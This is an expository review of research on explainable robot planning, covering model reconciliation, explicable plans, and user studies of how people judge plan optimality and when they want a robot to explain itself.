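# How people judge a robot's plan and when they ask it to explain: evidence from user studies

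## Plans, mental models and the prediction about when people ask

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with working out, in advance, a sequence of actions that takes an agent from its present state to a goal. The agent may be a robot crossing a damaged building or a car changing lanes on a motorway. Often a person, such as a passenger or a supervisor who has to approve the route, sees the plan, judges whether it is good, and may ask for an explanation if it is puzzling. Since 2017 a group of researchers, most of them at Arizona State University, has developed a theory of how people judge such plans and when they ask about them. According to the theory, people are puzzled because the information the robot plans with differs from what they believe, and this leads to a definite prediction about when they will ask for an explanation.

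### Why "optimal" needs a model

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from standard planning definitions. A planning model consists of the facts that can hold in the world, the starting state, the goal, and the actions available to the agent. Each action has preconditions (what must hold before the agent can take it), effects and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost. A satisficing plan reaches the goal but need not have the lowest cost.

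Costs, preconditions and starting facts all belong to the model, so the same plan can have a low cost in one model and a high cost in another. The cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$ is $C(\pi, M)$, and the lowest cost of any plan in $M$ is $C^*(M)$. A plan $\pi$ is optimal in $M$ when $C(\pi, M) = C^*(M)$. A sequence of actions that fails to reach the goal in $M$ has infinite cost there, so the same formula covers plans that look wasteful and plans that look impossible.

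Suppose a robot has to reach a room at the far end of a building, and two corridors lead there. The person supervising it has a floor plan drawn before rubble made corridor A slow to get through.

| Route | Cost on the person's map | Cost on the robot's map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor A | 4 | 12 |
| Corridor B | 7 | 7 |

The robot's best plan is B, which has a cost of 7 on both its own map and the person's. She expects plan A, which has a cost of only 4 on her map, so the robot seems to her to be wasting 3 units. On the robot's map, A has a cost of 12, which is 5 more than B. Both have reasoned correctly, and they disagree because their maps differ.

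The example treats the robot's map as the true one, but the theory does not require that. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) points out that the robot's model may also be wrong. The robot can explain its plan only in terms of what its model contains.

The person's model of the robot consists of what she thinks it can do and how much effort each action takes. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an autonomous car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. These moves are optimal given the car's sensing and steering, but they seem reckless to a passenger who assumes the car has the same driving abilities she has.

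Outside the laboratory, a robot can only estimate a person's mental model. As Sreedharan and colleagues put it, there is "no PDDL inside the human's head" (PDDL is the formal language planning researchers use to write their models). Experimenters can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the person a map.

### Two remedies

The robot can give the person the plan she expects. This is explicable planning, and in the example it means taking corridor A. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, set two conditions on such a plan. With $M_R$ for the robot's model and $M_P$ for the person's, they amount to:

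$$C(\pi, M_R) < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad C(\pi, M_P) \approx C^*(M_P)$$

In words, the plan must work for the robot and be optimal, or nearly so, in the person's model. Corridor A meets both conditions because it gets the robot to the room and has the lowest cost on her map, 4. Neither condition depends on the plan's cost to the robot. If the rubble had closed A completely, taking A would have failed the first condition, however much the person expected it. Kulkarni and colleagues treat the person's model only as a guide for the planner, because a plan that is optimal in it may be infeasible or far too costly for the robot.

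The alternative is to take corridor B and correct the person's map. This is model reconciliation. An explanation here is a set of corrections $E$, and three conditions define it:

$$C(\pi, M_R) = C^*(M_R), \qquad \hat{M}_P = M_P + E, \qquad C(\pi, \hat{M}_P) = C^*(\hat{M}_P)$$

The plan is the robot's own best plan, and the corrections turn the person's model into an updated model $\hat{M}_P$ in which that plan is also optimal. The single correction "A costs 12" is enough. Her map now gives 12 for A and 7 for B, so B is the best plan she can think of.

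Telling her "A costs 50" would work just as well arithmetically, but the definition excludes it because every correction must agree with the robot's model. Its designers note that without this rule the same method would produce lies. The optimality condition also requires an explanation to show that the plan is the best one, not just that it is possible. If the person's map showed B as a dead end, telling her that B is open would lower its cost on her map from infinity to 7. A would still look better at 4, so she would need the correction about A as well.

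One can read the whole scheme as an answer to "Why this plan?", which Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish from the narrower "Why not that other plan?", where the other plan is called the foil. Answering the narrower question takes only enough corrections to give the robot's plan a lower cost than the foil in the updated model, whereas the broader question covers every possible foil. With only two corridors, both questions have the same answer. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) starts from the person's own question and treats "why not A?" as a constraint that the person adds to the planning problem. In the corridor case, the planner would find the best plan that uses A, and the person could compare its cost of 12 with the 7 for B. Because this approach takes the request as given, it predicts less about when people will ask.

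A robot can also combine the remedies by choosing a balanced plan, which is less efficient than its best plan but needs a shorter explanation. A formula can set how much efficiency the robot gives up for a given reduction in the explanation's length.

### How much to explain

When the person's map has only one error, the robot has little choice about what to tell her. If there is also a third corridor, C, which costs 9 on her map and 10 on the robot's, the maps differ in two places and the robot has to choose what to explain. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues used three kinds of explanation in the rescue-map experiment, which they reported in a 2019 paper also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*.

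- A model patch explanation gives every difference between the two models: "A costs 12 and C costs 10."
- A plan patch explanation gives only the differences that touch actions in the plan. The plan runs through B, the two maps agree about B, and so the explanation is empty.
- A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the person's model: "A costs 12." The error about C can stand, because C looks worse than B either way.

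As the empty plan patch shows, explaining a plan by its own steps is inadequate because the reason for taking B often lies in A, which is not part of the plan. For the experiment, the researchers used a variant that contrasts the robot's plan with a particular plan the person might expect, based on whether the robot can carry out the expected plan. This explanation could presumably include rubble that closed A completely, but it would not necessarily show that the robot's plan is optimal.

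The algorithm searches for a minimally complete explanation by starting with the person's model and changing it to match the robot's, one correction at a time. After each correction, it solves the planning problem again to check whether the robot's plan is now optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues tested this in 2017 on standard planning problems, using simulated people whose models contained random errors. When the models differed in ten facts, the minimally complete explanation contained two or three corrections in a block-stacking domain and one or two in a planetary-rover domain. In a logistics domain with five differences, it contained four or five, so it was barely shorter than a list of every difference. The search also becomes much slower as the number of differences grows. On one block-stacking problem, it took about 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

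The smallest explanation is not always unique. Suppose corridor A consists of two stretches, each marked as 2 on the person's map when the true figure is 6. Correcting either stretch brings A's total to 8 on her map, which is more than B's, so the two explanations are equally short and the theory does not rank one above the other. People may well have a preference. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites a study in which users valued theoretically equivalent corrections differently, and Sreedharan and colleagues describe this as a preference for explanations about the effects of actions.

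A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more about the robot. The standard example is a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives. A person who knows neither fact will find the tucking pointless until she is told that moving requires a tucked arm. If she later learns that moving also requires crouching, but not that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch, the plan will seem to lack a step. A somewhat longer explanation can prevent this, but the 2019 experiment did not include explanations of that kind.

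### The prediction

Everything so far concerns when a person needs an explanation. The step to behaviour is short, and the 2017 paper takes it: when the plan differs from what the person would expect given her model, the robot "will be called on to 'explain' its plan." The same paper holds that a plan which is the best possible needs no further explanation for someone with the same model and the same powers of reasoning. Put together, these give a prediction with two halves:

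$$\text{the person asks} \iff C(\pi, M_P) > C^*(M_P)$$

People ask about a plan if and only if it is suboptimal in their own model. In the two-corridor case, the supervisor should ask when the robot takes B (7 against 4) and stay silent when it takes A (4 against 4). A is the plan that actually wastes the robot's effort, but she can't tell that from her map.

Asking about A would be over-asking, which means asking about a plan that is already optimal in one's own model. Not asking about B would be under-asking. Neither term implies a mistake, since the person may have good reasons that the formula leaves out.

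The hypotheses of the 2019 experiment included only half of the prediction, that participants would not ask about explicable plans. The other half, that they would ask about inexplicable ones, appears in the results, where Chakraborti and colleagues count the times participants "should have" asked according to the theory. An experiment that records requests for both kinds of plan can test both halves. The measure for each is the request rate, the share of plans shown for which participants asked for an explanation.

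The formula simplifies what people expect. Kulkarni and colleagues define the expected plans as the optimal plans in the person's model, and the prediction relies on that definition. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes the need for explanation more loosely, as surprise at behaviour that does not fit one's model of the other party. Its example is a toddler who makes an optimal chess move, where anyone watching would want to know how the move came about. Expected and optimal behaviour coincide only for an observer who expects the agent to plan well, which is reasonable for a route-planning robot but not for every agent.

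### Two assumptions

Two further assumptions are easy to miss in the formula. Both concern the person.

One assumption is that she can find the optimal plan in her own model. Her map determines the value $C^*(M_P)$, but she may not know it. With two corridors she will almost certainly find the best route, but ten successive two-way forks give 1,024 possible routes. If the robot takes B and she has overlooked A, B seems the best route and she has no reason to ask. If the robot takes A and she cannot rule out a better route that she hasn't spotted, she may ask even though A is optimal on her map. Difficulty finding the optimal plan can therefore make people ask either less or more often than predicted.

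The 2017 paper states its assumption that the person can plan as well as the planner. In a footnote, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement so that a plan counts as explained when its cost is within some margin $\delta$ of the optimum, $|C(\pi, \hat{M}_P) - C^*(\hat{M}_P)| < \delta$. With a margin of 4, the person would accept B without an explanation, because on her uncorrected map B costs only 3 more than the best plan. Choosing the margin would require data on how well people plan, and the 2024 textbook acknowledges that most work in the area still assumes perfectly rational observers.

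The other assumption is that she believes her model is right. B looks wasteful only if she trusts the 4 that her map gives for A. A supervisor who knows that the floor plan is old may see the robot skip A, conclude that something is wrong with A, and not ask why.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati discuss a more general observer of this sort, who holds several models of the robot at once and updates her confidence in each by Bayes' rule as she watches. One of these models is a catch-all for the possibility that none of her specific ideas fits. In an invented example, she begins 90 per cent confident that the robot works from a map like hers and assigns the other 10 per cent to the catch-all. She thinks a robot with her map would take B one time in twenty, while under the catch-all the chance of B is one in two. After she sees the robot take B, her confidence in the shared map falls to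 $0.045 / (0.045 + 0.05)$, or about 47 per cent. Whether she now asks depends on how much she cares to know what is wrong with A, which the cost comparison on her original map does not determine.

Doubt about the map can also lead a supervisor to ask for an explanation. When shown plan A, the best route on her map, she may wonder whether it is still the best route in the building. In the 2019 experiment, the researchers raised this doubt in the instructions by telling every participant that the map on the screen might differ from the robot's.

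## How people decide whether a plan is optimal

A supervisor who fully trusts her map still has to decide whether the robot's plan is good. The prediction reduces this decision to one comparison, $C(\pi, M_P) > C^*(M_P)$. She can find the left-hand side by tracing the plan on her map, but she has to work out the right-hand side herself.

To judge the plan, she needs to know the robot's goal, how to measure cost, at least one other plan for comparison, and how much extra cost counts as waste. The corridor example makes this easy. The robot is going to the far room, each corridor has a number on it, there is only one alternative, and 7 is clearly more than 4. In less tidy cases, she can get any of the four wrong.

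A supervisor can misjudge a robot's plan because she is wrong about its goal. If the robot takes corridor B because it also has to check a fire door there, a supervisor who doesn't know about the door will think the route is a detour. *Outcome or Strategy?* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes an observer who has to judge both whether the agent has the best goal and whether it has chosen the best way to reach it. Experiments usually tell participants the goal, so they judge only the route.

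A person can also judge a plan by the wrong criterion, for instance by counting metres when the robot is minimising time or battery use. Real plans often involve several criteria, and the judgement then depends on how much speed matters compared with, say, a lower risk of collision.

A person can show that a robot's plan is suboptimal by finding one better plan, but to show that it is optimal, they would have to rule out every alternative. In practice, people who call a plan optimal often mean that they looked for a better one and found none, so the reliability of their judgment depends on how well they looked.

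The threshold is partly subjective. It is zero under the strict prediction, and Sreedharan and colleagues' margin $\delta$ would raise it. The right margin may vary between observers and may depend on who made the plan.

### Searching for a better plan

Even small problems have too many plans to check one by one. In the travelling salesperson problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. *Perceived optimality of competing solutions to the Euclidean travelling salesperson problem* (Kyritsis, Gulliver and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of different tours of $n$ cities as $(n-1)!/2$, which is 181,440 for ten cities and 1,814,400 for eleven. Yet people who draw their own tours on a flat map come close to the shortest one, and the time they need grows roughly in line with the number of cities, so they must be finding good tours without looking at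 most of the others.

An observer can check a robot's plan by working out her own best route and comparing the two. She will notice if the robot's plan is much worse than hers, but she will miss any inefficiency in it if her own route is no better.

Psychologists have proposed that people might use shortcuts when they plan, such as looking only a few steps ahead, dropping a route that begins badly, or settling for the first route that seems good enough. *Approximate planning in spatial search*, an article about people looking for a hidden exit in a maze, argues from earlier evidence that models of human planning need a limited planning horizon.

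Each shortcut can lead people to overlook a better route when they check someone else's plan. An observer who looks only a few steps ahead, or who drops routes that begin badly, will miss a route that starts slowly but saves time later. An observer who settles for a good enough route may accept the robot's without looking for a better one.

People may not plan on the whole map. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, argue that people first simplify a task and then plan on the simplified version. The standard view is that they represent the task completely and save effort only in how they search it. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* models the role of visual attention in this simplification, using mazes on an 11-by-11 grid with six or seven obstacles. This complicates the theory of plan explanation, because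 experimenters treat the map on the screen as the person's model $M_P$. If the version in her head leaves out an obstacle, she may believe in a short cut that the map on the screen rules out.

### Comparing finished plans

People find it no easier to compare finished salesperson tours than to make one. Kyritsis and colleagues showed 120 unpaid volunteers four tours of the same cities and asked them to click on the shortest. Each volunteer did 50 trials, with 30 to 70 cities in each, and was told to work quickly but not carelessly. The volunteers picked the shortest tour 47 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A statistical classifier that used four measured properties of the tours, including their length, picked it 97 per cent of the time.

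These volunteers had a clear goal and four tours to compare, and they could see how long each tour's line was, but they still chose wrongly about half the time. They did not have to say whether any tour was optimal. Simple computer heuristics produced all four tours, so the best of them was not necessarily the shortest possible.

Appearance seems to influence such judgements. MacGregor (2017), in *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*, gave 20 volunteers ten seconds to say which of two tours of the same points was shorter, using pairs whose lengths differed by less than 2 per cent. When one tour crossed itself and the other did not, they judged the crossing tour to be longer 66 per cent of the time. When neither crossed itself, they chose the one enclosing the smaller area as the shorter 62 per cent of the time. (Kyritsis and colleagues, who cite this result, give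 the effect of area the wrong way round.)

Looking for crossings is sensible because uncrossing two lines always shortens a tour, so the shortest tour never crosses itself. But a tour with a crossing can still be shorter than one that looks tidier, and in nine of MacGregor's ten sets of tours it was very slightly shorter. In a further experiment, 20 new volunteers judged tours with several crossings to be no longer than tours with one. People appear to treat any crossing as a sign of a bad tour, without considering how much length it adds.

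With ten seconds and almost equal lengths, the volunteers had to judge mostly by appearance, so these experiments show which cues people use, not how accurate they are when they have time. MacGregor links the results to Sarah Carruthers's proposal that people who can't tell when they have reached an optimum must be working on some other task. A supervisor asked whether a route is optimal may likewise be judging whether it looks direct, in which case a route that doubles back would seem wasteful even if it were optimal.

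Something similar may happen when people judge the program behind the behaviour. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* describes experiments with maze-solving programs and suggests that participants may have formed a rough impression of what each chunk of a longer program did, and probably did not trace it step by step. The experiments did not test this directly.

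### What people expect from the planner

The same plan can look better or worse depending on who made it. In *How Optimal is Too Optimal?*, DeStefani, Sohn and colleagues (2022) had people solve the travelling salesperson problem and had people rate others' solutions for intelligence or for how human they seemed. The raters expected human solutions to be less optimal than an algorithm's. They also expected human solvers to look only a short way ahead and to consider local factors, such as the nearest next city, together with the overall shape of the tour.

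DeStefani and colleagues published these experiments only as an abstract, without sample sizes. In a small earlier study by the same group, *Efficiency in Solving the Traveling Salesman Problem as Predictor of Perceived Humanness* (De Stefani, Sohn and colleagues, 2018), 25 online participants judged five human solvers and one AI agent. The less efficient performances seemed more human to them.

These results give some support to the assumption that people expect a robot to plan optimally, but they are evidence against assuming that people expect the same of a human. An observer might therefore overlook a small detour by a human colleague but find it odd in a robot. Neither study tested this, since the raters judged how human or intelligent a solution seemed, not whether it was efficient enough.

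Kryven and colleagues tested in 2016 whether people rate a planner's intelligence partly by how things turn out. Their twelve participants evidently judged the quality of the search rather than the luck. They watched 30 short films of a mouse searching a maze for food and rated each mouse from 1 to 5. The mouse knew the layout but not where the food was, so a good search could be unlucky and a poor one lucky. Mice that searched optimally scored 4.7 when they were lucky and 4.6 when they were not. Mice that made occasional inefficient moves scored 4.1, and highly forgetful mice that moved almost at random scored 1.6.

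In a second experiment with 30 online participants, half the films stopped after the mouse had chosen a room but before it found the food. In these shortened films, participants rated optimal choices 3.5 and suboptimal ones 3.3. A statistical grouping classed 19 participants as judging by strategy, and even they rated optimal choices only 0.32 points above suboptimal ones when the film was shortened. The other 11 judged by outcomes and surface cues, and did not reliably distinguish optimal from suboptimal choices when the outcome was missing.

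A supervisor approving a plan is in a similar position to the viewers of the shortened films, because she has to judge it before the robot has done anything. But she has more information than they did, because she sees a whole route rather than a single choice, and the outcome doesn't depend on luck if her map is right.

*Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) found more sensitivity to planning in three later maze experiments. Participants judged by both the quality of the plan and the outcome, and they still judged by the plan when they did not see the outcome. The weight they gave to each correlated with their cognitive reflection, roughly the ability to stop and check an intuitive answer. The researchers conclude that people judge by plans when they have enough context and mental resources, and otherwise by outcomes.

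### Working out why one plan costs more

A person who finds a better plan may not understand why it is better. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, asked 20 participants to explain such differences. Each participant read four planning problems, about a delivery, a satellite, a building project and a planetary rover, and saw the optimal plan for each. They then answered two questions per problem about why adding a constraint made the best possible plan worse or left the problem with no solution, giving 160 explanations in total.

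In the delivery problem, a driver has to take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. With a refrigerated truck, the best route goes to the grocer first and takes 25 minutes of driving. Without refrigeration, the meat spoils after 21 minutes, so the driver has to go to the butcher first, and the driving takes 35 minutes. "The truck takes a longer route" describes the difference, while "the meat would spoil" gives its cause. Krarup and colleagues counted 123 of the 160 explanations as causal and 37 as only descriptive.

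They also checked whether the factors people cited could account for the difference. For each factor, they removed it from both versions of the problem, solved both again, and measured how much of the gap had disappeared:

$$\text{share of the gap explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{gap without the factor}}{\text{original gap}}$$

If the meat never spoiled, both trucks could take the 25-minute route, so the gap would vanish and the share would be 1. Of the 265 factors that participants cited, 159 closed the gap completely, 58 closed part of it and 48 made no difference. A factor that closed only part of the gap is not necessarily a mistake, because the researchers tested each factor separately and many explanations contained several factors.

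The irrelevant factors are more informative. In one satellite question, participants cited the time needed to switch on, calibrate or switch off an extra instrument 21 times. The satellite could do these things while doing something else, so they did not lengthen the plan. The participants had read the problem correctly but had added up times that overlapped. Since the researchers told them which plan was worse, the study can't show whether they would have worked that out themselves.

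### How often people are right

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, tested whether people notice when a robot's route is not optimal for the priorities they were given. The robot had to deliver a package in a building, and its route involved a trade-off between travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, meaning how far it went through private areas. Each participant received a set of priorities in the form of prices, such as \$1 per second of travel, then looked at three routes on three maps and decided whether each was the best available at those prices. Half of the routes in the experiment were optimal at the participant's prices. The other half were optimal for different priorities, which the robot had used to plan them.

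The researchers recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of 99. All had extensive experience on the site and had passed a test on applying the prices. The paper mentions no payment, either for taking part or for right answers.

All participants saw the route on the map with its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness. A control group of 49 saw only this. The other 50 also received contrastive explanations, which showed one to three alternative routes. Each alternative improved on the robot's route in one respect, and the explanation gave the size of that improvement and what would get worse in exchange.

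An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a participant's prices are \$1 per second and \$50 per expected collision, and every route is equally intrusive. The robot's route takes 300 seconds with 0.2 expected collisions, so it costs \$310. In its explanation, the robot shows an alternative that takes 260 seconds with 0.6 expected collisions and states that the time saved is not worth the extra risk. At the participant's prices, the alternative costs \$290, so the robot's route is not the best one for her. Without the explanation, she would know that the robot's route costs \$310 but would have to find the cheaper route herself.

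The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by about 3.8 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Sukkerd and colleagues also describe participants as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the effect because odds are not probabilities. They do not report raw percentages, but their regression implies the following rates of correct verdicts for a typical participant and question.

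| | Robot's route was the best | A better route existed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without contrastive explanations | 68% | 44% |
| With contrastive explanations | 89% | 75% |

Without the explanations, people accepted 56 per cent of the routes that weren't the best, which is worse than chance. They accepted 68 per cent of the best routes, so they barely distinguished between the two. This would be expected if people accept a plan when they can't find a better one. They probably didn't misunderstand the prices, since they had to calculate the total cost of each route and the researchers excluded anyone whose answers were unreasonable.

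Participants did not seem to notice the difficulty. The control group's average confidence was about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, and it was about the same whether or not a better route existed. People who miss a better route therefore feel about as sure as people who correctly accept the best one, so they have no particular reason to ask for an explanation. Contrastive explanations raised confidence by 0.42.

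Language models have made another kind of bad plan common, one that reads well but does not work. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a classical planner with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. In the task, a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. The classical planner was always right. The researchers set GPT-4o's share of correct plans at half, which approximated its accuracy at the time. Its wrong plans either included an impossible step or failed to reach the goal, so participants were checking whether a plan worked, not whether it was optimal.

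Thirty participants judged two plans from each of four versions of the planner and earned a bonus for correct judgements. They correctly judged 88 per cent of the classical planner's plans and 76 per cent of the language model's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would not show that people judge plans more accurately when the planner is more reliable, because a participant who accepted every plan would be right about all of the classical planner's plans and half of the language model's.

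Participants' accuracy in judging the language model's plans rose significantly, to 88 per cent, when the plans came with an explanation. But the explanation stated whether the plan was right before participants gave their verdict, so this result measures how far they accepted the answer they were given. In a fourth version, participants could choose a step from which the model would rewrite its plan. Accuracy was 69 per cent and average trust rose from 4.1 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale, but neither differed significantly from the plain version. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have checked a revised plan less carefully because they assumed revision had fixed it.

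### Three errors and what can repair them

People can misjudge whether a plan is optimal because they miss a better plan, use the wrong costs or have the wrong map. Model reconciliation can help only when the person's model contains a mistake.

A person can miss a better plan without making such a mistake. Suppose the supervisor and the robot have the same map, which includes a footbridge route with a cost of 5, but the robot's planner returns a satisficing plan, corridor B, with a cost of 7. If she overlooks the footbridge, she will call B optimal. Because their models agree, the robot has no difference to explain. Showing her the footbridge route would help, much as Sukkerd and colleagues' explanations showed people the alternatives they had missed.

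A supervisor's wrong estimate of a plan's cost can be corrected if it comes from a false belief about the robot. If she thinks it drives as fast on carpet as on tiles, one correction about carpet may be enough. Correcting her beliefs won't help if she knows the right figures but adds them up wrongly, as participants did in the satellite problem. It also won't settle a disagreement about priorities. If she is in a hurry, learning that the robot assigns a high cost to collisions would explain its slow route, but the route would still not be the best one for her.

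The theory was built for cases where the supervisor's map is wrong, and telling her that corridor A costs 12 corrects it. On a larger map, she may still miss a better plan after the correction. The rescue-map experiment tested both when people asked for explanations and whether they judged the plan optimal after receiving them.

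## What makes people say they want an explanation

A supervisor who thinks a plan is wasteful may not care why the robot chose it, and one who thinks it is fine may still be curious. The prediction leaves out both cases because it assumes that the request follows directly from the comparison of costs. Some researchers have asked people whether they would like a robot to explain what it has done. Participants gave up nothing by saying yes, so these studies measure a stated wish. The studies cover surprising and failed behaviour as well as inefficient behaviour, which helps identify what about a plan makes people want an explanation.

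### Inefficiency among other kinds of trouble

In the broadest of these studies, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 186 participants 16 videos of a robot at work, covering seven kinds of situation.

| Situation | Videos | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 4 | The user asks for tea and the robot brings it |
| Suboptimal behaviour | 2 | The robot takes a long time to grasp an object, with slow and unnecessary movements |
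| Error | 2 | The user asks for film recommendations and the robot talks about restaurant bookings |
| Inability | 2 | The robot tries to fetch some crisps, but they are too high |
| Uncertainty | 2 | The robot is unsure of its path |
| Norm violation | 2 | The robot drives between two people who are talking, and they have to step back |
| Unforeseen circumstances | 2 | On its way to the kitchen, the robot meets a door with an out-of-order sign |

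The other suboptimal video showed the robot taking a poor path, which is the closest any of them came to the corridor example.

After each video, participants rated six things the robot might do next on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The robot could apologise, explain why it acted as it did, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment.

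Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every situation except success, when the robot simply did what the user had asked. The other responses suited fewer situations. People wanted an explanation of inefficient behaviour, as they did of errors and inabilities, even though an inefficient robot still finishes its task. The results for inefficiency and success both agree with the prediction.

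Coming first or second out of six does not show how much people wanted the explanation, though, because a response rated 3 would still come first if all the others were rated 2. The researchers also compared how strongly people thought an explanation was necessary in each situation, and found statistically significant differences. In a news item from his doctoral programme, STAI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (2024), Wachowiak gives norm violations and uncertainty as examples of cases where people want an explanation. He does not say that they rank highest, but they are hard to explain with a theory based on cost, because the robot that drives between two people may well be taking the shortest route.

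That route can still be suboptimal under the theory if the observer's model includes a penalty for disturbing people. But researchers could account for almost any wish for an explanation by adding such a penalty afterwards. For a fair test, they have to set the penalties in the observer's model beforehand, which they can do with a map but not with a video of everyday life.

Participants seem to have been particularly interested in the reason for the robot's behaviour, and to have had little interest in a running commentary. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) asked several language models the same questions, using written descriptions of the videos. GPT-4 usually gave a 4 or 5 to suggestions that the robot say what was happening or what it would do next, while people often rated the same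 suggestions between 1 and 3.

People's answers to the same video varied widely, and the researchers found no significant correlation between preferences and individual traits such as general attitude to robots.

### Surprise

According to the theory, a plan puzzles people because it differs from the one they expected, so surprise should predict whether they want an explanation. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) tested this in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* with an online survey about a robot that helps in a kitchen. Their 33 volunteers came from universities and were mostly aged 25 to 34. Each saw a picture of the kitchen and read at least three of six scenarios, which described a household task and something unexpected the robot did.

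In the paper's main example, a user asks the robot to clear the cups from a table and load them into the dishwasher. The robot is near the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it, because it cannot open the door with its hands full. A user who doesn't know this will think the detour is pointless.

For each scenario, participants rated their surprise from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) and said whether they would like the robot to explain its action. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the 120 answers. This models the odds of a yes, meaning the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. With $s$ for the surprise rating, the result was:

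$$\text{odds of a yes} = 0.22 \times 3.30^{\,s}$$

Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds by 3.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62), a regression coefficient of about 1.19. If the ratings were entered in the regression as 1 to 5, the formula implies the following chances.

| Surprise rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of wanting an explanation | 42% | 71% | 89% | 96% | 99% |

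Each extra point of surprise more than triples the odds that people say they want an explanation. Wang and colleagues describe this as people being more than three times as likely to want one, but the probability rises by less than that. It goes from 42 to 71 per cent between ratings of 1 and 2, and hardly changes between 4 and 5. The 42 per cent at a rating of 1 means that people who were not surprised at all still often said they wanted an explanation.

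The regression had a pseudo R-squared of 0.21. This number compares the model with a simpler one that ignores surprise and gives every answer the same chance of being a yes. A value of 0 means the surprise ratings add nothing, and 1 means they predict every answer perfectly. Wang and colleagues incorrectly interpret it as a share of variance.

Assuming the measure of fit is the common version, due to McFadden, the study's other statistics allow it to be converted into probabilities. They imply that about 77 per cent of all the answers were yes. A model based only on that rate would assign the answers people gave an average probability (geometric mean) of about 59 per cent. Adding the surprise ratings raises this to about 66 per cent. Surprise clearly helps to predict who wants an explanation, but much of the variation has some other source.

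This result may slightly overstate how strongly surprise is linked to wanting an explanation. The same person reported both, so people who tend to answer strongly on everything would create a correlation between the two. The regression also appears to treat the 120 answers as independent, although they came from 33 people, so the interval is probably too narrow. Every scenario described something odd, so the survey can't show how often people want an explanation of ordinary behaviour.

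Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the key facts behind the action, such as the closed dishwasher door, scored highest at 4.38. A long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, while explanations that named only the action or only the overall goal scored 1.53 and 1.59. This pattern fits model reconciliation fairly well, since people preferred a few relevant facts they were missing to a restatement of the plan or a list of everything the robot knew.

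### Failure

People have an obvious reason to want an explanation when a robot fails. Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, analysed valid answers from 372 participants in an online experiment. The participants watched a video of a robot that someone had asked to hand over a cup. The robot never picked it up. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the participants did not know that.

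The experiment had six versions. The robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it, each with or without a headshake. The researchers intended these movements to hint that the cup was out of reach. Participants wanted an explanation in all six versions. The hints themselves needed explaining, because participants took the headshake for disobedience and found the purpose of the arm movements unclear.

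The prediction matches this result, but the test was not demanding. For a participant who thinks the cup is within reach, doing nothing and waving an arm at the cup both have infinite cost because neither ever achieves the goal. She should therefore ask for an explanation in every version. The experiment included no version in which the robot succeeded, so it can't show by itself that the failure made participants want an explanation. Wachowiak and colleagues' study partly fills this gap because it included videos in which the robot succeeded.

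The handover experiment shows that people can want a failure explained without finding it especially surprising. According to *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024), the original report found that participants were neutral about how unexpected the robot's behaviour was when it looked at the cup without shaking its head, whether or not it also moved its arm. They found the behaviour more unexpected when the robot did nothing or shook its head. They wanted an explanation in all of these conditions.

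Some failures also surprise people more than others. Ngo and colleagues had 24 people watch in person as a robot tried to move blocks into a tray. On a seven-point scale, people rated it about one point more unexpected when the robot grasped at a block that wasn't there than when it failed to move a block that was too far away or too big.

### Why cost, surprise and failure need separating

A plan can look inefficient without being surprising. A supervisor who has watched the robot take corridor B every morning for a month will expect it to do so again tomorrow. On her map, B still looks worse than A (7 versus 4), so she is predicted to ask for an explanation, but she won't if she cares only about surprises.

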